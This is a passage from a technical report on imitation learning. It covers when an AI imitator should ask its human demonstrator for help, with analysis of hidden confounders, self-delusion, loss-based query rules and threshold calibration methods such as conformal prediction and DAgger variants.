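Suppose a driver often comes to a fork with two exits. On each trip a barrier blocks one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, and she takes the other. The imitator cannot see the barrier, so her choices look to it like tosses of a fair coin. After enough answers, all its leading candidates give each exit a probability of one half. That forecast is correct, and nothing else the imitator sees would improve it. Because the candidates agree, the imitator does not ask her anything under either the top-set rule or a rule based on mutual information. It then drives alone and takes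 the blocked exit half the time.

| | Driver | Imitator alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, left is free | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Goes right, right is free | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Goes left, left is blocked | 0 | 1/4 |
| Goes right, right is blocked | 0 | 1/4 |

The car goes left half the time in both columns. The imitator has copied how often she takes each exit, but not how her choice depends on the barrier.

Paired answers can expose this, as they did for the unsafe patch on the frozen lake, but only if the barrier is in the same place for both answers.

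### The fairness condition

Most of what Cohen and colleagues prove still holds at the fork. The imitator's queries become rare and its action probabilities converge on the driver's. But the guarantee that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator are also unlikely under the imitator fails. It needs an extra condition, which they call *fairness*. An environment is fair if what happens next may depend on the actions taken so far but not on who chose them. A demonstrator is fair if her choices don't depend on who chose the earlier actions.

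The proof shows why the condition matters. It compares the probability of a whole course of events under the imitator with its probability under the demonstrator. If π^i is the imitator's policy, π\* the demonstrator's, and μ the probability of each observation *o*, the ratio when the imitator acts alone is

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi^i(a_t)}{\pi^*(a_t)} \times \frac{\mu(o_t \mid a_t,\ \text{imitator chose})}{\mu(o_t \mid a_t,\ \text{demonstrator chose})}$$

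While the true policy is in the top set, the fraction containing the policies stays close to or below one. Fairness makes the second fraction exactly one. At the fork, however, the probability of meeting a barrier after turning left is one half if the imitator chose and zero if the driver did, so that second fraction is infinite. The imitator meets a barrier on half of its trips, though the driver never meets one.

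Cohen and colleagues explain fairness roughly as the environment and demonstrator having no access to the imitator's internals. A designer who checked only for that would wrongly conclude that the fork is fair, because the barrier has no such access and stops any car that takes the wrong exit. The fork is unfair because the history leaves out the barrier, and the driver's choice carries information about the barrier that the imitator's choice does not. A camera that showed the barrier would make the environment fair again, since the same exit would then have the same consequences for the driver and the imitator.

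The travel agency simulation was designed to be fair, because its clients judged only the record of recommendations. But a real client might have told the agent over the phone that he was tired of fish. An imitator that drew from exactly the right probabilities would still sometimes send him to a fish restaurant that night.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) uses the example of an imitator that learns to drive from visual data and so cannot hear the car horns that the human driver hears. It offers an algorithm for deciding whether imitation is possible when the imitator and the human observe different things. The answer depends partly on whether the hidden fact affects anything the imitator can observe. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier negative results as cases where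 a feature influences the expert but is not reflected in anything the learner observes. If the cars ahead braked for the barrier, for example, the imitator could learn to watch their brake lights.

### When the imitator trusts its own guess

If the barrier stays in place all day and the car passes the fork many times, the imitator can work out from experience which exit is free. But its own choices can also lead it to the wrong answer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but without the expert's knowledge of where the prize was, correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. It also correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the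 prize.

Now the model chooses for itself. It picks a box at random, and then treats the choice as if the expert had made it. Since the expert only opens the box with the prize, the model concludes that it has found the prize, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The correct probability is still one half:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac12$$

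The notation do(*a*) means that someone set the action from outside, without the knowledge that normally guides it. The imitator should treat its own actions this way and learn only from their effects.

Self-delusion also defeats rules for when the model should ask the human for help. Before choosing, the model has one bit of uncertainty about where the prize is. After choosing, it calculates that its uncertainty is zero, although it has learned nothing. A model that asked for help only when it was unsure about the hidden fact would stop asking as soon as it had made an unaided guess.

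Real evidence may not correct the error. Suppose the driver takes the free exit 95% of the time, and after each turn a sensor reports whether the exit was free, with 80% accuracy. The imitator guesses left, and the sensor reports that left is blocked. The imitator should now believe there is a 20% chance that left is free, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8. If it mistakes its own guess for the driver's choice, it multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and arrives at 83%. If it goes left again and the sensor again reports a blocked exit, the figure rises to 96%. The imitator grows more confident after each warning because it gives its own left turn more weight than the sensor's report.

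Swamy and colleagues studied this behaviour, called *latching*, in a game with five levers. One lever is correct for the whole episode, and the expert knows which one and mostly pulls it. Each pull brings noisy feedback. They compared a learner that treated its own past pulls as if the expert had made them with one that didn't. In one setting where the first learner failed, it picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right 20% of the time even after 2,000 steps of feedback. The other learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

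Small changes in the noise could switch the deluded learner from success to failure. A short calculation shows that, with two options and both error rates below one half, the learner can stay stuck on the wrong option whenever the feedback is wrong more often than the expert. A more reliable expert therefore makes this latching more likely, because the learner puts more trust in choices that it wrongly attributes to the expert.

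The posterior weights avoid part of this problem because they count only the demonstrator's own choices, but the candidates can bring it back. If the barrier stays put all day, a candidate that predicts "the same exit as last time" fits the driver perfectly. After the imitator guesses an exit, that candidate predicts the same exit again. The driver also isn't fair in the technical sense, because she always repeats her own last exit but would repeat the imitator's only if it happened to be free. Cohen and colleagues use histories that record who made each choice, so the designer can include a candidate that repeats only the driver's choices.

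Training can also remove the habit. Swamy and colleagues taught a simulated running robot to reach a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the robot received only a signal showing whether it was above or below it. When the robot learned only from recordings of the expert, giving it its last five steps of history made it perform worse, because each action in the recordings predicts the next one well. With DAgger, whose training data include the robot's own mistakes and the expert's corrections, the same history caused no sharp decline. Each result comes from only four runs.

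An imitator can't always rely on learning the hidden fact from experience instead of asking. The guarantees of Swamy and colleagues concern average performance over a very long episode, so early mistakes don't count, and in their game a wrong pull has no lasting consequences. The guarantees also hold only if the hidden fact stays the same long enough for the history to reveal it. If the barrier moves between trips, what the imitator learns on one trip doesn't help on the next. The imitator also has to ask before turning if hitting the barrier once would wreck the car.

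### Asking what someone meant

A person's intention can be hidden in the same way as the barrier. An assistant may know exactly how often people want the left-hand bin without knowing which bin this person wants. More data about people in general won't help, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model of people's choices, but the person can remove it in a few words. Answering a clarifying question usually takes the person less effort than answering a full query, because they supply only the missing fact and leave the action to the machine.

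The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* has to tell an unclear request from a task it can't do. It samples ten possible action sequences from its policy and predicts how each would turn out. A language model describes the outcomes, then answers a multiple-choice question about which fits the instruction. The last option is always "none of the above". Every option whose probability reaches a cut-off goes into a set. The cut-off is chosen using 80 labelled examples so that the set should contain all the acceptable options at least 85% of the time.

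If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user to choose, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a human to correct its movements, and it trains on the corrections.

The probabilities come from a calculation that separates what the user wants from what the robot can do. The language model first lists possible intentions θ behind the instruction, then judges each option *y* under each intention:

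$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{instruction})$$

Suppose the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole. A language model that judges the options directly tends to favour the right-hand hole strongly, because it is the only action sampled. If the model first considers that the user may be left-handed, with a probability of 10%, for example, it assigns that 10% to "none of the above". If the set includes both options, the robot asks the user to clarify the request. If the user turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" fits, and the robot requests a demonstration of the skill it lacks.

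The paper tested the method on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. On the cup task, an earlier method without calibration or questions raised the success rate 45 percentage points above that of the unaided policy when instructions were clear, but only 15 points when they were ambiguous. For ambiguous instructions, clarifying questions added another 15 points, and training on human corrections added 15 more. Each group had 20 trials, so each 15-point gain amounts to three more successful trials.

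The method also needed less physical help than two alternatives. The table gives the average share of steps on which a human intervened.

| Task | *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | Human decides when to step in | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut onto a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The comparison counts a clarifying question as one step of intervention, which understates the burden if the user is busy elsewhere. EnsembleDAgger's figures may be high partly because it has trouble when more than one action is acceptable. The demonstrations covered both bins and both holes, so its networks could disagree about which to use even when the robot could reach either. The paper's own method assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct, and the paper leaves relaxing that assumption to later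 work.

### Whether models ask when a question would help

Language models don't reliably ask even when the human has the missing information and is ready to give it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a human sees the target pattern and an AI model sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The human describes a piece, and the model has to find and place it. With the board shown as an image, GPT-4.1 placed the wrong piece almost half the time but asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns. GPT-5.5 asked on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Nearly all the questions were specifically about the confusable piece, so the models could ask good questions when they did ask.

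Poelitz and colleagues checked whether the models asked questions at useful moments by comparing turns where the model in the original recordings had placed the wrong piece with turns where it had placed the right one. GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the wrong-piece turns and 11.1% of the right-piece turns. When a written description replaced the image, the rates were 29.4% and 26.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two models asked too rarely to show any pattern. The recorded errors are an imperfect guide to when GPT-5 needed to ask, because a turn the original model got wrong might have been easy for GPT-5.

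Part of the problem is that some kinds of ambiguity barely change the models' stated uncertainty. The researchers had each model state a probability for every piece and measured the entropy of those probabilities. As instructions went from over-specified to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. But when they kept the instruction the same and added pieces that resembled the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the entropy hardly changed. A model often switched its highest probability from the right piece to a similar one, with almost the same confidence, rather than spreading probability over the look-alikes.

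A query rule based on this entropy would therefore work poorly. A model that asked whenever its entropy was above the median would query the human on 57% to 68% of its wrong placements, but also on 41% to 48% of its correct ones.

Alternatively, the machine can announce what it is doing, so that the human can compare it with what only she knows. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to 210 people in five groups and asked whether they would accept each placement. One group could see the board. The table covers the other four, who judged from the model's message alone.

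| Message | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus a hedge when the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
| Description, plus a hedge that the researchers put on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |

The description alone helped people reject errors without making them reject more correct moves. Hedges based on the model's own entropy made people more suspicious of everything, and people told right from wrong less well with them than with the description. This is unsurprising, because on these turns the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. The participants were judging recordings, so people busy with a live task might read the descriptions less carefully.

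An imitator at the fork could likewise announce "taking the left exit" and give the driver time to object. She would have to keep listening, which takes more of her time than being left alone but less than driving.

### Asking when the answer would reduce expected loss

The blocked exit and the unclear request both suggest replacing "ask when ignorant of the policy" with a broader criterion: ask when the answer would reduce expected loss by more than the question costs. If *c* is the hidden fact and ℓ(*a*, *c*) is the loss from action *a*, the reduction is

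$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,c)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,c)\mid \text{answer}]\Big]$$

Lin and colleagues propose a similar target for language-model agents. They argue that the target should be whether the behaviour at each step would change the outcome, not how likely the whole run is to fail.

The criterion's result depends on what counts as a loss and how the imitator estimates it. The table applies the criterion to the driver at the fork, to a demonstrator who tosses a fair coin between two equally good exits, and to a user who wants a cup in one of two bins but hasn't said which. Each loss counts as 1.

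| | Blocked exit | Coin toss | Unclear request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the policy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reduction if any departure from the human's choice is a loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reduction if only a bad outcome is a loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same, with outcomes estimated from demonstrations alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loss for departing from the human's choice is the same for the driver and the coin-tosser, so an imitator that used it would ask about every toss. With a loss for bad outcomes, the imitator behaves correctly in all three cases. It asks the driver on every trip, even after a thousand answers, provided the loss from asking is less than half the loss from a blocked exit.

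The last row is the difficult case. In the demonstrations, every exit the driver took was free and every cup went into the bin its owner wanted. A model that learned from those records alone would predict success whatever it did, just as the model with the two boxes always predicted the prize, so it would assign no value to asking. The criterion therefore can't detect hidden context by itself, and the designer has to tell the imitator that such context exists or find a way for it to learn this.

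One way to detect a hidden cue is to compare the results of the imitator's choices with the results of the same choices made by the driver. An imitator that guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding ten barriers in a row, so the difference would soon be obvious, but only because the imitator had hit some barriers. It is safer to compare the answers of two drivers at the same fork at the same moment. If both were tossing coins, the chance that they would agree ten times in a row would also be about one in a thousand, so such a run is strong evidence that they are responding to something. It doesn't show that the thing matters, since both might be following a sign to a slightly more scenic road. Someone still has to find out what they are looking at and what happens to a car that ignores it.

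The criterion for asking should also account for whether the human cares about the choice. The experiments in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* treat "move the cup to a bin" as an ambiguous instruction, so the robot should ask which bin. But if the user would be happy with either, the answer doesn't reduce the loss. A rule based on loss can distinguish this user from one with a firm preference if it includes an estimate of how often people care which option is chosen, but a rule that only counts plausible options can't. An answer may also be useless because the robot can't act on it. For example, a robot that can only reach the right-hand hole gains nothing from learning that the user wants the left one, unless it can then call for help.

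For an imitator that is still learning, the loss has to include the later choices that an answer would improve. Because the criterion averages over the candidates, it handles unlikely ones poorly, as the gain rule does. A candidate with a weight of one in a million adds almost nothing to the expected loss unless the harm it predicts is about a million times the burden of asking a question.

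## Setting thresholds and query probabilities

A query rule gives the imitator a number, such as a distance between candidate policies or an information gain in bits. The designer still has to decide how large that number must be before the imitator interrupts the demonstrator. The natural starting point is to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a wrong choice.

### What a mistake can cost

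Suppose every action has a loss ℓ(*a*) between 0 and *L*, and the imitator draws from a distribution *q* where the demonstrator would draw from π\*. Its extra expected loss is

$$\sum_a \big(q(a)-\pi^*(a)\big)\,\ell(a) \;\le\; L\sum_a \max\{0,\;q(a)-\pi^*(a)\} \;=\; L\,d$$

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The extra loss reaches *L* × *d* only if every action the imitator takes too often costs *L* and every action it takes too seldom costs nothing. If a question costs *c*, a cautious imitator asks when *L* × *d* exceeds *c*. With a maximum loss of 100 and a question that costs 1, it asks when *d* is above 0.01.

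The demonstrator's randomness doesn't add to *d*. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin and the imitator does the same, *d* is zero and asking her isn't worthwhile. But this assumes that an action leads to the same loss whoever chooses it, which is false at the fork with the hidden barrier. The loss must also include the action's later consequences.

The imitator can't calculate *d* exactly without knowing π\*, but it can average *d* over its candidates. In the vegetarian question, the candidates give "yes" a probability of 1/3 or 2/3. If the less likely candidate has weight *w*, the average distance between the imitator's forecast and the right candidate is 2*w*(1 − *w*)/3.

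| Lead of "yes" over "no" | Odds for 2/3 | Average distance | Extra loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.167 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.066 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 0.0051 | 0.51 |

The imitator therefore stops asking once one answer leads the other by seven, which takes about 21 answers, whereas under the half-bit entropy rule it would never have stopped.

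This calculation counts only tonight's loss, but an answer also improves later choices. Suppose 4,000 more nights lie ahead. Extending the lead by one takes about three answers and halves the loss on every one of those nights, so asking is worthwhile until the lead reaches 16, after roughly 48 answers. Planning for thousands of nights instead of one only about doubles the number of questions, because the loss falls exponentially as the lead grows.

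If the imitator averages over the candidates and stops asking at a lead of seven, there is one chance in 129 that the other candidate is right. The imitator would then lose up to 33 a night and never ask again. A more cautious designer can instead have the imitator use the top set, taking the minimum probabilities *m*(*a*) and rescaling them to sum to one. The imitator's distance from any member of the top set is then at most the query probability θ. For the vegetarian question, θ is 1/3 while both candidates are in the set, so the imitator keeps asking until one of them drops out, at a point that depends on α.

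### Choosing α

The true policy stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/*w*\*, where *w*\* is its prior weight, so α should be well below *w*\*. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude lower. But a smaller α means more questions, and Cohen and colleagues' bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities grows as α⁻³.

The travel agency's imitator gave equal weight to 531,441 candidates and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. The table compares that choice with two less cautious ones. The estimated number of answers for three clients is based on the earlier calculation that the true value gains one net doubling every three answers.

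| α | Chance of losing the true policy, at most | Estimated answers | Bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 230 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 290 | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000005% | 420 | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |

In this example, each tenfold cut in α multiplies the bound by a thousand but adds only about 30 answers. A designer who chose α by looking at the bound would have set it far too high, giving up caution to save a small number of answers.

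The designer can use the bound to see which quantities could slow learning in the worst case, but not to predict how many questions a run will need. Even if the imitator began with all its weight on the true policy, the bound would exceed the run's 32,768 steps unless α were above about 0.27, which would limit the top set to three candidates. To forecast the number of questions, the designer has to simulate the imitator with demonstrators drawn from the list.

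Estimating *w*\* is harder. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance, because it depends entirely on the prior. If the candidates are weighted equally, *w*\* is one divided by their number, but few realistic lists are so simple. A designer who aims for a 1% risk but overestimates *w*\* a thousandfold ends up with α/*w*\* = 10, which guarantees nothing. A designer who underestimates it by the same factor needs about 90 extra answers in the travel agency example. It therefore makes sense to guess low, at least where the candidates are easy to tell apart.

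If α is a fixed fraction of *w*\*, the query bound grows as the fourth power of 1/*w*\*, so halving *w*\* multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest pre-training, in which the human makes the first choices. If each answer halved the combined weight of the wrong candidates relative to the true one, 20 answers would raise the true policy's weight from 1 in 531,441 to more than one half. The designer could then use α = 0.005 for a 1% risk. The bound would fall enormously, to about 8 × 10⁹, but it would still be too loose to predict the number of queries.

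Pre-training helps little if most candidate policies behave alike during those first answers. The designer should choose situations in which the candidates disagree, including unusual ones where a mistake would be serious. An unlucky run of answers can also make a wrong policy look more likely than the true one. After 30 answers to the vegetarian question, the right probability is typically favored by about 1,000 to 1, but the wrong one is favored about 2% of the time.

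### Cut-offs and random asking

The cost calculation gives a cut-off above which the imitator always asks and below which it never does. The minimum rule instead asks with probability θ. For example, if policies A and B give L probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, and both are in the top set, θ is 0.1.

If the maximum loss is 100 and each question adds a loss of 1, a cut-off on θ makes the imitator ask at every step, which adds 1 per step. Under the minimum rule, questions add only 0.1 per step. But if A is the true policy, the imitator then takes L with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, which could add another 5. The cut-off is better with these values.

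If the maximum loss is only 5, the cut-off rises to 0.2 and the imitator never asks. Its weights then never change, and it can lose up to 0.28 per step forever. Under the minimum rule, the imitator needs about 1,200 steps to gather the 120 answers that remove B. Questions and losses could total up to 420 by then, but add nothing afterwards. On these worst-case figures, random asking has the lower total after about 1,500 steps. Its main advantage is that it eventually settles small disagreements.

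The gain rule similarly sets the probability of asking to η times the expected information gain. Cohen and colleagues require only that η be positive when they use the rule for BoMAI. A value of 1 is low for an imitator that faces large losses. When the vegetarian question is evenly balanced, the gain is 0.08 bits, so the imitator would make about eleven choices before its first question, each with a possible extra loss of 16.7. With η = 12, it would ask almost immediately. The bound on the total number of queries grows only as the square root of η, so in the travel agency this change raises the bound from about 480 to about 1,700.

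A designer can also use a gain of *I* bits to bound the loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the average distance between the forecast and the right candidate is at most √(0.35 *I*). To guarantee an average below 0.01, the imitator would have to keep asking until the gain fell below about 0.0003 bits. This is stricter than necessary, because at a lead of seven in the vegetarian question, the gain is still 0.003 bits, which allows an average distance of up to 0.03, but the actual average is 0.005. The imitator should therefore use the distance instead of the gain whenever it can calculate the distance directly.

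*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) randomises the decision in another way. Its agent seeks reward and can defer to a mentor. The agent takes its most probable world models until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%, and finds the plan whose worst-case value across these models is highest. It then draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posterior, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were right. It defers if this reward exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

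All values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter give. If the mentor's value is 0.9 and the worst-case value is 0.4, the gap is 0.5 and the agent defers with probability 0.25. With a gap of 0.01, it still defers with probability 0.005, so it can eventually notice any possible improvement, however small. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent's value approaches or exceeds the mentor's, provided the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models.

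A mentor's randomness doesn't create a gap by itself, so it won't by itself keep the agent asking. But because the test compares rewards, not policies, the agent can stop asking as soon as its own plan is good enough, even if it has little idea how the mentor chooses. An imitator that has to match the mentor's probabilities would need a different test.

### Margins, and what changes when the human is random

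A simple alternative for deterministic candidates is the margin rule that Vanessa Kosoy sketched in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The imitator acts only if the candidates predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, the largest total weight that harmful candidates could have. If ε = 0.01, it acts when the two groups weigh 0.30 and 0.20, but asks when they weigh 0.300 and 0.295.

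Kosoy thought extending the rule to humans whose actions are random was mostly a technical complication. Another commenter expected about ε²/δ² queries in that case, where δ is a lower limit on the true policy's weight. Cohen was less sure the extension would be easy, because a sequence of probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible when every term is 0 or 1. He didn't know whether this would cause trouble here, but an example shows how it might.

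Suppose the human goes left or right with equal probability. A harmful candidate assigns the same probabilities, except that at step *t* it shifts 0.1/*t* from one side to the other. An imitator that followed it would average about 1.4 wrong turns in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit. But the evidence from each answer depends on the square of the shift, and the squares have a finite sum. Even if the human answered at every step forever, the evidence against this candidate would average about 0.05 bits in total. If the human were deterministic, a single wrong prediction would rule a candidate out.

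Other designers use a margin between actions instead of a margin between groups of candidates. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study an expert whose answers are noisy, where the learner's aim is to take the action she would most probably take. The learner predicts her probabilities and finds the *margin*, the difference between the two highest. It also works out Δ, the furthest that any model still consistent with her answers could be from its prediction. It asks when

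$$\text{margin} \;\le\; 2\gamma\,\Delta$$

where γ depends on how the model turns its scores into probabilities, and is 1 if the scores are already probabilities.

Suppose γ is 1 and Δ is 0.1. If the learner predicts that she goes left with probability 0.7, the margin is 0.4, so it goes left without asking. Her answers are far from certain, but no plausible correction to the model would change which action is most likely. At 0.55 the margin is only 0.1, so the learner asks until Δ falls below 0.05. If the aim is to take her most likely action, this rule works much better than an entropy cut-off, which would make the learner ask at 0.7 however well it had established that probability.

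If she chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the true margin is zero and the learner may keep asking indefinitely, although both actions are equally good. Sekhari and colleagues count the steps on which the true margin is at most some small number ε. Each of these steps adds at most one question to the query bound but only ε to the bound on the learner's extra mistakes. A designer could avoid this waste by weighing mistakes against questions. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, the learner can stop asking once it is sure that the true margin is below 0.01, because the expected harm from choosing the wrong action is then less than that of asking.

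When actions change what happens next, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm counts only the close calls that the expert's most likely actions would have led to. A driver may be hesitant in emergencies she rarely gets into, and those aren't counted even if the learner gets into them. They also prove that asking can be essential when the expert is noisy. They construct a task of *H* steps in which a learner that can only study recordings needs on the order of 2^*H* of them, about a billion for 30 steps. In a simulated pole-balancing task, their algorithm performed as well as learners that always received answers, while asking far fewer questions.

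### Distance thresholds that depend on the length of the run

The cost rule limits how often the imitator departs from the human, whereas Plaut and colleagues limit how bad each departure can be. Their agent asks the mentor for help when its situation is too far from any in which she took the action it is about to take. They assume that the added risk of copying her is at most proportional to that distance. The agent also asks at random, at a fixed rate, because its learning algorithm needs answers from ordinary situations.

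Both settings depend on *T*, the number of steps in the run, and *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* sets the distance threshold to *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 1) and the rate of random questions to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). The total risk is roughly the number of mistakes times the distance threshold, and with these settings it shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The table gives the settings for a million steps.

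| Dimensions | Random questions, 2024 paper | Random questions, 2025 paper | Distance threshold, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of steps | 3.2% of steps | 0.001 |
| 10 | 72% of steps | 53% of steps | 0.28 |

The agent asks less often with the newer settings, but in ten dimensions it still hands over more than half of its first million steps through random questions alone, not counting those triggered by distance. Reducing the random share to 10% would take a run of 10²² steps. A robot that works from camera images has far more than ten dimensions, so a designer can use the structure of the rule but not these numbers. Not knowing the run length *T* in advance is a smaller problem, because the agent can assume a short run and start again with double the length each time it reaches the end.

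The random questions in this design come at the same rate however much the agent has learned. They take up the mentor's time, but they guarantee that some answers come from situations in which the agent is not uncertain.

### Settings used with robots

Robotics researchers usually choose a score and adjust its threshold until the robot asks a tolerable number of questions. SafeDAgger, a method from 2017, trains a second model to predict how far the robot's action is from the expert's, and asks for help when the predicted gap exceeds a threshold. If the predicted gap hovers around the threshold, control may pass back and forth between robot and human every few steps, which is tiring for the human.

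LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to prevent control from switching frequently between the expert and the imitator. The expert takes over when the predicted gap between their actions exceeds the upper threshold, and keeps control until the actual gap falls below the lower one. Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as more questions in total but fewer separate interruptions. This is a good exchange when getting the person's attention burdens them more than answering the question does. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the lower threshold was a tenth of the upper one in simulation and a quarter of it on a real robot.

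Neither method separates ignorance from randomness. Suppose a driver's steering on a familiar bend varies with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, and the robot has learned her average exactly. Her action will be more than 5 degrees from the robot's about 40% of the time. A model that predicts the gap accurately will predict a large gap on this bend, however much data the robot has. If the lower threshold is 1 degree, only 13% of her actions will be close enough to let the robot take over again, so LazyDAgger's second threshold can prolong the interventions that her randomness triggers.

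Other methods start from how much time the person has to help. ThriftyDAgger works with a budget for interventions. A simple way to turn a budget into a threshold is to use a percentile of recent scores, so that a budget of 5% of steps corresponds to the 95th percentile. This makes the workload predictable, but a budget works better as an upper limit than as a target. If the designer keeps updating the percentile, some steps will always be in the top 5%, so the robot will use the whole budget even when it has nothing left to learn. It will also stay within the budget in a completely new environment, where it ought to ask far more.

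A percentile rule can require several high scores in a row, as Diff-DAgger does for some tasks. If scores on different steps were independent and each had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 200-step episode would almost certainly contain at least one false alarm. Requiring two high scores in a row would cut the chance to about 38%, and requiring three would cut it to about 2%. Real scores tend to stay high or low for several steps, so the improvement is smaller in practice. The robot also has to keep acting during the extra steps, which is a bad idea if a single action could do lasting damage. At a familiar fork, a run of high scores is no better evidence of ignorance than one high score.

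### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a chosen error rate instead of by hand-tuning. With 99 held-out examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the model's error scores, and a new example's score will be at or below it at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, but the new example has to come from the same source as the held-out ones, and the 90% is an average over situations.

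KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, applies this to a language model that chooses among possible next steps. If more than one step passes the cut-off, KnowNo asks the human. This works well when the human has a particular step in mind but the instruction doesn't make clear which one.

If an imitator only has to match probabilities, the same rule makes it ask about randomness as well as ignorance. For both the fair coin and the trick coin from the start of the report, a set that contains the result 90% of the time has to include heads and tails before the first toss. After one toss, the trick coin's set shrinks to one option, but the fair coin's set always has two. The imitator would therefore ask about every toss of the fair coin, even though it already knows the odds. Calibration ensures that the sets contain the outcome as often as intended, but their size still reflects total uncertainty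 rather than ignorance alone.

ConformalDAgger, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, recalibrates while the robot works. It puts an interval around the robot's predicted action and adjusts the interval's half-width *q* whenever the expert provides an answer:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{miss}_t - r)$$

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, *r* is the miss rate the designer will accept, *p* is the probability of receiving an answer at that step, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. The method keeps separate values for the two ends of the interval. With *r* = 0.1, one miss widens the interval nine times as much as one hit narrows it, so the width settles where one answer in ten is a miss. Dividing by *p* makes each adjustment larger when answers are rare. The robot asks the expert when the interval is wider than a threshold.

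The long-run miss rate approaches *r* for any sequence of situations and answers, even if the expert changes her behaviour. The guarantee is much weaker for short runs. If errors lie between 0 and 1, an answer arrives at every step and γ is 0.1, it allows a miss rate of up to 21% after 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work for limited periods, and they rely on experiments to show that the intervals are useful.

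In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the place an expert preferred. In one condition, the expert switched to a different place partway through the 15 rounds of deployment. The expert also gave unprompted answers on 20% of steps. Zhao and colleagues set every method's threshold so that the robot asked few questions before the switch.

| | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
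| Share of steps with an answer from the expert, when she switched | about 60% | about 30% |
| Highest share of her actions outside the robot's interval | 40% | 100% |
| Share outside the interval at the end | 20% | 40% |

The extra answers let ConformalDAgger learn the new goal faster. SafeDAgger also asked too little after the change, while LazyDAgger asked more than ConformalDAgger. When the expert's goal stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well. Each result is an average of five runs.

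Results on a real robot arm were similar. The arm had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line, and the expert then began to wipe in zigzags. ConformalDAgger's queries increased, bringing human control to about 35 time steps, and after retraining it wiped a more distinct zigzag than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did. LazyDAgger's queries followed a similar pattern but did not occur in every episode.

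An ensemble misses this kind of change because its members learned from the same old answers, so they still agree with one another after the human has changed her mind. A top set that has narrowed to one candidate has the same problem. ConformalDAgger can detect the change because it compares the robot's prediction with what she does now, rather than measuring disagreement.

The method needs a person to start the process, because the interval's width depends only on past answers, not on the robot's current situation. On the real robot, the width began each episode well below the threshold, so the robot couldn't ask its first question until unprompted answers had widened the interval. Without them, the robot would have kept wiping in straight lines. The researchers also still had to pick the threshold, which was 0.07 on the real robot.

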